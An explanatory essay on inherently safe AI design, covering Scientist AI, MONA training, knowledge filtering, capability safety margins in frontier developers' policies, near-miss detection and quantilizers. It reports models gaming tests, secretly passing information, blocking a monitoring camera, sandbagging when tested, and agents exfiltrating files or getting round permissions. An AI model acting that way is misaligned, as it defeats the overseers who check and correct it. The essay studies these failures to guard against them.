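Filtering also seems to work only on facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. A tendency to exploit a faulty score is even harder to filter, because it can come from the training process rather than the training data.

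In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose replacing AI agents with a different kind of system, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on building smarter systems safely. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who also work on the project, describe agency as a combination of available actions, goal-directedness and intelligence. They plan to limit the first two while increasing intelligence.

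A system that only answers questions could still have aims. A model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people, who have aims of their own, and a model rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to flatter or mislead them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose two remedies in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

The first is to rewrite the training data so that it separates claims from facts. If an author writes that a drug works, the data records only that the author wrote it. Whether the drug works is treated as unknown, and the system has to estimate the probability that it does. The system can then learn from what people say without learning to repeat it.

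The second remedy is never to reward the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast starts a run on the bank. The system could learn to make such forecasts if it were rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true, but it gains nothing from them if it trains only on a fixed set of past data. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance.

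From this they derive a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even when a safety check screens its answers:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error before training begins, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For example, with invented figures, if one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a hundred times more common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and that $C$ is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. The multiplication is sound, but they support both numbers with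 arguments, not measurements. The argument is strongest against the problem of search, because a training process that never scores the effects of answers does not directly steer the search towards manipulative ones.

The substitute is not yet a finished system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the component that separates claims from facts but does not give a complete algorithm for it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026), the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

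The safety case also covers only hidden goals inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of it. Agents are a serious omission, because a programmer can turn a machine that forecasts the consequences of any action into a planner just by adding a loop that lists possible actions and picks the one with the best forecast. Bengio and colleagues would put any such loop in separate code that people can audit, and have the predictor block actions whose estimated risk is too high. But a loop that tries many actions until one is allowed will tend to find those whose harm the predictor has underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse again. A cautious risk threshold would help, but nobody can say how cautious it should be without knowing how large the predictor's errors are.

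### Rewarding only the next step

Kletz's third move is to keep the dangerous substance but make it milder. Bengio and colleagues mention one way to do this for agents, which is to ensure they can plan only over a short period. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method with a similar purpose.

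In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. An action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, even many steps later. This is how a system learns to plan ahead, but it is also how it learns to prepare a cheat in one step and collect the reward in another. MONA cuts off the later rewards. In their place it adds an overseer's judgement, $A_t$, of how useful the action is likely to prove. Leaving out the usual discount for delay, the credit for an action at step $t$ is

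$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \cdots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, therefore supplies the foresight. The system can still take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can predict those benefits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the tests were judged on their own merits, so the model gained nothing from making them weak. In the second, a model handled loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training led it to secretly pass information from the first step to the second. The third was a simple grid game, in which an ordinarily trained agent learned to block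 the camera monitoring it. MONA prevented the cheating in each setting, without anyone having to detect it first.

These were toy problems that the researchers had built to contain a cheat that took several steps. MONA does not prevent a cheat that fits within a single step, so its protection depends heavily on how developers divide the work into steps. The method also limits developers who want AI systems to discover strategies that people have missed. A chess program trained this way would not learn a sacrifice whose point its overseer could not see, even if the sacrifice won every game. One could reply that a cautious developer should do without a strategy nobody understands, at least where a mistake would be serious.

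### Models that people can read

A simple chemical plant has fewer valves for someone to open by mistake. The AI counterpart is a model simple enough for people to read. A popular alternative is to keep a complicated model and produce an explanation of it afterwards. Varshney and Alemzadeh say this is not inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

Suppose a hospital uses an unreadable model to decide which patients can go home. An analyst finds a three-line rule that agrees with the model in 98% of past cases, and the doctors read the rule and see nothing wrong with it. The model still makes the decisions, and all of the dangerous ones could be in the 2% of cases where it departs from the rule. The rule may still be useful for inspecting the model, but it has not removed any hazard from it.

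Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that readable models may score lower on the usual measures of accuracy, but think lower uncertainty makes up for it. That is a reasonable trade for predicting which employees will resign. It is not yet possible for general-purpose models, because nobody has built one whose whole decision rule a person could read.

Scientist AI partly meets Varshney and Alemzadeh's requirement that the explanation be part of the calculation. For harder questions, one component proposes statements that bear on the answer, the predictor gives each a probability, and the system calculates its answer from them. However, each probability still comes from a neural network that people cannot read, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that are never put into words.

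### When the useful ability is the dangerous one

Hydrogen is easy to leave out of an airship because the airship only needs a gas much lighter than air. Helium gives about 93% as much lift and does not burn. With a general-purpose AI model, the useful ability and the dangerous one may be the same. A model that can find security flaws in order to repair them can also find them for an attacker, and no filter could keep the first skill while removing the second. Similarly, an agent that can plan a complicated project can also plan a harmful one.

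Knowledge is easier to separate, but not perfectly. Rathi and Radford's experiment removed medicine as a whole, which few developers would accept in a product. Their filter also slightly lowered scores in biology, a closely related subject, while leaving more distant subjects unaffected. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but they warn that their filters discarded a lot of text and that standard tests might miss the effects.

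One response is to keep the knowledge and control who gets it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine a subject to certain weights during training so that developers can delete them afterwards. A single training run then yields a full version for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and a reduced version for everyone else. So far the method has removed only stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, such as Spanish. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in a single model, which reveals it only when the operator's software inserts a hidden marker. In Kletz's terms, the two-version method removes the hazard from what most people use, although someone still has to protect the full version. The marker only controls access to the hazard, so *Mark, Don't Erase* recommends it as one layer of protection among several.

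A model can also acquire knowledge that its developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave their filtered models the relevant summary with each one. The models did well because they could still understand and use the summaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model can gain missing abilities in the same way through online search. A further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful material blocked this route, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

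O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can look something up, so can the person using it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a fact on one web page, but less so for an agent that reads hundreds of papers and puts together what no single one contains. They also see an advantage in the weakness, because a company that keeps its model's weights private could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and leave everyone else with the filtered model.

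Developers may not adopt even a proposal that works if it requires them to give up too much. Dung and Mai call this sacrifice the safety tax, and point out that AI systems from 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but that nobody would agree to build only those. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of predictions, people buy agents to get work done, and a system that only predicts does not do that work. Using Scientist AI to check an existing agent would carry a much lower safety tax, because a company could keep its agent. But the agent would remain as capable of harm as before, so safety would depend on the check.

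## Can a safety margin be set for an AI system?

If developers cannot design a dangerous ability out of an AI system, they can still try to stop well short of the point where it would do serious harm. Bridge engineers do this by comparing load with strength, but these terms have two quite different meanings for AI. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat the conditions in which a model is used as the load, and ask how much worse than necessary its errors could become. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, treat the model's own ability as the load and the protection around it as the strength. The failure point is the level of ability at which that protection is no longer enough.

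### A reserve against unfamiliar cases

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may not know how closely its patients resemble the people in the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh use the symbol $\theta$ for whatever is unknown about the cases ahead. $R(h,\theta)$ is the average loss of model $h$ if $\theta$ is the truth, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the loss of the best model anyone could have chosen knowing $\theta$. The designer then looks for a model that keeps one of these two quantities small:

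$$\text{factor: } \max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\qquad \text{margin: } \max_{\theta}\big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital's patients may turn out to be mainly young or mainly old:

| | Error rate if patients are young | Error rate if patients are old | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2% | 10% | | |
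| Model A | 4% | 12% | 2.0 | 2 points |
| Model B | 3% | 16% | 1.6 | 6 points |

A designer would choose model B to minimise the ratio but model A to minimise the difference. Under the ratio, one extra error per hundred young patients weighs as much as five per hundred old patients, because the best achievable error rate is much lower for the young. If every wrong diagnosis does about the same harm, the difference is the better measure.

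This kind of reserve covers uncertainty about data, such as training examples that differ from later cases or are wrongly labelled. It covers only the possibilities that the designer included in $\theta$, and it assumes that the loss measures the right thing, so it does not protect against a faulty proxy. Both formulas also compare the model with the best achievable one, not with a point of failure. For example, Model A misdiagnoses 12% of old patients even though it is never more than two points worse than it has to be.

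Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a similar factor for fairness, which would limit the expected harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else. This limits only the ratio, so a model that harmed both groups severely and equally would pass.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "safety margin" differently again, to mean the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on the open road. Unlike in bridge engineering, a larger margin here is worse, because it measures lost performance rather than spare capacity. The paper also classes deliberate manipulation of the model's inputs as a security problem, separate from safety.

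### Stopping short of a dangerous ability

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework that limits a model's ability in this way. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The frameworks define capability thresholds, which are the abilities that would make stronger protection necessary. One threshold in the original policy (Anthropic, 2023) was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. Another was success at half of a list of tasks that tested for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without help.

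Under that policy, Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the real threshold. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months in case people had found better ways to use it. If a model triggered the warning and the stronger protection wasn't ready, the company would pause training.

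The two numbers fit together like the load and strength of a bridge. Let the dangerous level be $D$, so that the alarm is set at $D/6$. In the worst case a model is just below the alarm at one test and gets four times as much effective compute before the next:

$$4 \times \frac{D}{6} = \frac{2}{3}D$$

The model would then still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger. Google DeepMind took a similar approach in its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. The company aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, using warning tests that would leave an adequate buffer before the next round.

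Anthropic dropped its sixfold figure after about a year. In October 2024 it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a buffer of that size, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The company thought this posed little risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

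The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no numerical buffer. Its change log explains that the science of testing is not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of every competitor, but says it may pause at other times.

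One threshold in the current policy still depends partly on forecasts. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it is met if Anthropic observes "or expects" capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Including expectations allows the company to act before it has a model capable of that speed-up. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing, a year at double the rate is equivalent to using 81 times as much.

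Google DeepMind's later frameworks, such as the September 2025 version, also keep the idea without the original numbers. They use an alert threshold to flag that a model might reach a critical level before its next test.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) makes the margin a general requirement. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and that people or the model itself may get round the safeguards.

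These correspond quite well to a bridge engineer's worries about heavier loads, faulty calculations and weak materials. But the code gives no number or unit. Two companies could sign it, look at the same test results and set very different margins, and an inspector would have trouble proving either wrong.

### How long the margin lasts

A bridge that can bear twice its permitted load will keep most of that reserve for decades if people maintain it. An AI company's reserve shrinks every time its models improve. If an ability doubles every $T$ months, a margin of a factor $k$ lasts

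$$t = T \log_2 k$$

The best-known doubling times are for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimates range from 89 days, for models released since 2024, to about 207 days over a longer period, so a doubling time of four months falls within that range.

| Doubling time | A factor of 4 lasts | A factor of 10 lasts | Factor needed for 9 months' warning |
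|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6 months | 10 months | 8.5 |
| 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 4.8 |
| 207 days | 14 months | 23 months | 2.5 |

Raising the factor from 4 to 10 gives only two-thirds more time. The last column matters more to a company that needs nine months to build better protection, because the right margin depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody knows in advance. Measuring a margin in time has a partial precedent in engineering. Hansson notes that engineers sometimes express a safety factor as the ratio of a part's estimated design life to its actual service life.

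Task length is not a measure of danger. A model that can do a week of bookkeeping is not more dangerous than one that can find a serious security flaw in an hour. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can do doesn't double the harm it can cause, and a small improvement could matter a great deal if it supplied the last missing step in making a weapon. The table shows how quickly a margin can disappear if the dangerous ability grows at the same rate as task length, but nobody has established that it does.

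Growth may also speed up while the margin is in use. METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by an index that combines benchmark scores. A margin on that index that once lasted a year would now last a little over six months, with a range of about four to eight months.

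The same interval shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, which falls well inside the range of 1.5 to 2.8. Even with unusual access to the company, METR could not have determined from this index alone whether the model had reached it.

### Why the measured distance may be wrong

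Engineers find the strength of steel by pulling samples until they break, but testers cannot find the limit of a model's abilities this way, because a failed attempt may only mean that they asked in the wrong way. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it was not possible to put a true upper bound on what a model can do. Its rules therefore counted any ability that someone could bring out with further work costing up to 1% of the original training. A year later it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of many answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

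Simple techniques such as retrying can greatly improve the results a user gets from a model. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A tester who gave the model only one attempt would underestimate what a user willing to retry could achieve with it.

A model can also improve after the test without any change to its weights, if someone connects it to a better search tool, writes software that breaks its work into steps, or sets many copies to work together. In the worst case under Anthropic's original scheme, a model had a safety margin of a factor of 1.5 left, and a good new tool might use that up in a day. Tests every three months were meant to catch such improvements, but Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months because frequent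 testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. This was a reasonable compromise between the frequency and quality of tests, but it gave unnoticed improvements longer to build up.

Some tests become useless because the model is too good at them. If one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and its successor solves all 50, the successor may be slightly more capable or many times more capable. The test can no longer show whether the safety margin is a factor of 6 or 1.5. Companies can write harder tasks, but those take longer to prepare and run, while the models keep improving. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that this required more subjective judgement than it would like.

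A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The strength of steel does not depend on whether it is being tested, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2023 policy anticipated that a future model could conceal its capabilities from some tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its own analysis, including the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes, that models have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

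Evaluation awareness undermines a safety margin more than ordinary measurement error does. If tests underestimate every model by about half, a developer can double the buffer. But if a model hides an ability only when it recognises a test, the error may be zero for weak models and large for strong ones, so a correction based on past models would fail when the developer needed it. Recognising a test does not prove that a model is hiding anything, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

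The shape of the distribution also causes trouble, as it does for the strength of steel. Suppose testers score a model's attempts at a harmful task. The average is 50, the standard deviation is 10, and an attempt needs 100 to succeed. If the scores follow a normal curve, about one attempt in 3.5 million succeeds. If they follow a curve with fatter tails but the same average and spread (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), about one in 1,500 does. Testers with a few dozen attempts could hardly tell the two curves apart, but someone who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly have no successes under the normal curve and would expect six or seven under the other.

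### What repeated success did at Tacoma Narrows

Engineers can also reduce a safety margin because earlier designs have succeeded. By the time the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in Washington State in July 1940, engineers had been building longer and slimmer suspension bridges for decades. In their theory, the weight of a long bridge helped keep it stiff, so the deck needed less stiffening, and each slender bridge that stood seemed to confirm this. The Golden Gate Bridge, finished in 1937, has a main span of 4,200 feet and a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, a depth-to-span ratio of 1 to 168. The girders of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, finished two years later, had a ratio of about 1 to 209.

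The state's engineer had planned trusses 25 feet deep for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The consultant Leon Moisseiff, one of the leading bridge designers of his day, replaced them with girders 8 feet deep under a main span of 2,800 feet, a depth-to-span ratio of 1 to 350. This made the bridge much cheaper. Four months after it opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it broke apart.

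The bridge was easily strong enough to resist the steady push of such a wind. It collapsed because the wind and the moving deck reinforced each other, an effect the designers' theory left out. Deeper and heavier decks had protected earlier bridges from this danger, although nobody had added the extra stiffness for that purpose. Designers who trusted the theory saw that stiffness as waste. A reserve against unknown failures will often look like waste, because nobody can point to the failure it prevents.

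Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, notes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) that systems tend to migrate towards the edges of safety, and that optimising a design for cost or weight pushes it towards the edge of what is feasible. He adds that such designs can be robust to the hazards their makers know about but fragile to new ones.

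AI companies face similar pressure. Every model released without a disaster makes the next one seem safer, even if it is much closer to a threshold. A developer can also move the threshold as its models approach it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating early signs of autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger protection and made them a "checkpoint" that would lead to further tests. It said that it had chosen the trigger when it understood the threat poorly, and that abilities at that level didn't call for the stronger standard.

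That may well have been correct. Some of the early lines were guesses, and a company that could never revise them would waste effort on harmless models. But Moisseiff also had technical reasons, and they were good by the standards of 1940. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer relaxed a line because it learned something or because the line had become inconvenient. GovAI accepts the later move away from fixed commitments because it considers honesty about constraints better than promises a company won't keep. That is a fair point about promises, but being honest about constraints does not restore the safety margin.

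### Why keep a margin that nobody can measure?

A crude margin can still help by giving a company more time to respond when it is slow to notice a change. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is an example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic conceded in a filing for investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

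On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The documentation for its newest released model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

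If METR is right about July, the warning came almost four months late. At a doubling time of four months, that delay would use up nearly a factor of two of the safety margin. It appears to have done no serious harm, because the threshold was some way below catastrophe. If Anthropic had set the threshold exactly where the danger began, a late warning would have been far more serious. This supports setting the threshold early, but it is only one case, and nobody knows how much of the margin was left.

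*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause limits what the public can do with the models, but it would not by itself limit their use inside the company, and The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. A margin for automated research therefore has to apply before a company uses a model internally, not just before it sells access.

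Dietterich gives a different reason for keeping margins, which is that they can turn near misses into warnings. In his account, engineers define a machine's hazardous states, put a margain around each one and install sensors that detect when the machine enters it. For a car, the hazard might be a collision, and the margin a minimum distance from other objects. Engineers get a record each time the car comes too close, whereas without the margin their first record might be of an accident. If near misses become more frequent, they can look for the cause before anyone is hurt.

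Simple sensors miss some near misses. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car may record a distance of more than two metres and detect no problem. To detect the near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't moved. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss and says AI still needs methods for detecting such events.

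The same thing can happen with an AI agent. Suppose an agent tries to copy confidential files to an outside server and fails only because the server is down. Developers who log only completed transfers would not see that luck alone prevented a leak. To learn from such cases, they need to record attempts as well as results, and to check each time whether the agent stopped on its own, a safeguard stopped it, or something unrelated got in the way.

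Near-miss detection also avoids some of the problems with capability margins. Developers can notice that a model's agents are trying to get round their permissions twice as often as last month without knowing how far the model is from catastrophe. Dietterich warns, however, that general-purpose AI could cause a very wide range of harms and, outside narrow applications, has no defined conditions of use. Engineers can put sensors only around the hazards they have thought of. He also points out that no method of detecting unusual cases is guaranteed to catch every new kind.

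Training can also make near-miss records less reliable. If developers train a model to produce fewer recorded near misses, it may learn to avoid detection by the sensors instead of avoiding the hazards. They would do better to keep data from some sensors out of training and to investigate any sudden fall in recorded near misses.

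## Can we limit how hard an AI system optimises?

A safety margin marks the limit a machine should stay within, but a mechanism still has to keep it there. On a steam engine, that mechanism is the governor. In the 1780s James Watt fitted his engines with a pair of heavy balls on a spindle that the engine turned. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, and when it slowed, they dropped and opened the valve again. This kept the speed roughly constant however many looms the engine was driving.

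An engine governor needs a quantity to measure and a valve that controls it. The right quantity to measure in an optimiser is not obvious. Researchers have proposed limiting the score a system aims for, how far its choices depart from ordinary ones, and how long it is trained.

### Settling for a good enough score

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that scores above a set level. A satisficer that has to earn $10,000 on the stock market can stop looking once it finds a plan that earns $10,000, whereas a maximiser would keep looking for one that earns more.

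However, a plan that earns $50 million by crashing the market also meets the target, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer a gentler one. Its choice may depend on which acceptable plan it finds first. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the trading, because a machine that earns as much as it can will very probably earn $10,000. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this an obvious objection to satisficing. The announced paper, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, proposed the quantilizer as a more precise version of the same idea.

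### Choosing at random from the better actions

A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives every available action a probability, for example how likely a person would be to take it.
2. It ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It keeps the best-scoring actions, down to the point where their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction $q$.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

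If $D(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, the quantilizer's probability (apart from an adjustment for an action that straddles the cut-off) is

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $q = 1$, the system imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that only takes actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

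Suppose, with invented figures, that the base distribution describes a firm's human traders:

| Action | Base probability | Score | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trades | 90% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilful trades | 9.99% | 8 | 99.9% | 0 |
| A scheme that crashes the market | 0.01% | 100 | 0.1% | 100% |

The quantilizer raises the average score from 5.3 to 8.1. The crash is ten times as likely with the quantilizer as with the human traders, and it is certain with the maximiser.

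No action can become more than $1/q$ times likelier than it was under the base distribution. This leads directly to a bound on harm. If $c(a)$ is the hidden cost of an action, and costs are never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one with $q = 0.01$ has at most a hundred times. As with a safety factor, the designer does not need to know in advance what could go wrong.

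Taylor also proved that no other method can get a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee on cost. Suppose a designer wants the expected cost to stay within ten times the base level, wherever the hidden costs lie. No action can then become more than ten times likelier than it was originally, because all of the cost might lie on that one action. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ gets the highest expected score within this limit by making the best-scoring actions ten times likelier, working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

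### What repetition does to the bound

The bound applies to a single decision. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one in 10,000 chance. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Plain imitation would have a chance of about 0.1%. To keep the figure below 1%, the designer would have to raise $q$ to about 0.1 and accept a less capable system.

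This calculation assumes that each disaster happens within one decision, but a harmful plan can consist of steps that are each ordinary. If the quantilizer chooses each step separately, every step can become $1/q$ times likelier, and a plan of $n$ steps can become $(1/q)^n$ times likelier. With $q = 0.1$, a six-step plan can become a million times likelier. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans keeps the factor at $1/q$, but choosing among the best 1% of thousand-step plans improves each step much less than choosing among the best 1% of actions every time. Later mathematical work extends the guarantee to long sequences, assuming that the hidden cost is a sum of costs from the separate situations the system reaches.

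Training in rounds could weaken the bound in a similar way. Suppose a company trained a model to imitate a quantilizer, then used that model as the next base distribution. Three rounds at $q = 0.01$ would also allow a factor of a million, although each round would allow only a factor of 100 over the one before.

### The base distribution has to be safe

The safety of this approach depends on how often the base distribution leads to disaster. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million decisions, someone would have to observe about three million decisions without a disaster. People's past behaviour may also be a poor guide to what they would do with abilities they have never had.

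*explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, argues that quantilizers choose from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, so they are very unlikely to do something extreme. This is true only if mild actions can score well. Suppose the task is so ambitious that only extreme actions achieve it, and these make up 0.5% of the base distribution. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer would take an extreme action half the time.

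A thousand trivial variants of one dangerous action could fill the top fraction if the designer listed every possible action and gave each the same weight. If the base distribution instead reflects how often people take each action, the variants only divide the original action's small probability between them.

Taylor's guarantee also has a less obvious requirement. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divided a system's true performance into the score it receives and a hidden part that the score leaves out. The guarantee holds if there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be. Without one, large hidden benefits can cancel out large hidden costs in the average and so conceal them. For example, suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100, so the average is zero. If the costly half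 scores higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ loses 100 every time. Carey proved that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers on three simple games whose scores he had made misleading. In one, a simulated one-legged robot received points for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop along. The ordinary optimisers got high scores but performed badly, and the quantilizers outperformed them in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's summary that quantilization beats the alternatives on these tasks is therefore too generous. The quantilizers only approximated the method in the theorem, because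 they had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games.

### The limiter that developers use

Developers of language models commonly use a looser limiter, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Further training then makes the first model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is only a proxy, developers subtract a penalty when the new model $\pi$ departs from the one they started with, $\pi_0$. Training looks for the model that maximises

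$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \qquad\text{where}\qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $U$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the original model's, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

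A quantilizer limits how many times likelier any action can become, whereas the KL penalty depends only on an average over actions. Suppose the original model would give a certain answer once in a billion times, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The answer is now a million times likelier, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 because the model still rarely gives it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could have raised the answer's probability to one in ten million at most, even though its own KL divergence can be as large as 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). A small KL divergence is therefore not evidence that every action stayed within a small factor of its old probability.

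Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this gap matters. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, which can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. With a light-tailed error, such as one that follows a normal distribution, the probability falls at least exponentially as the error gets larger. The probability of a heavy-tailed error falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Earthquakes and financial losses are examples of heavy tails.

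If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are models with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof takes all answers whose reward exceeds some large cut-off $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. Since each is worth more than $t$, the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

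$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

where $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. The table applies this to a gain of at least 10, with one heavy tail ($\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$) and one light tail ($\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$):

| Cut-off | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
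| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

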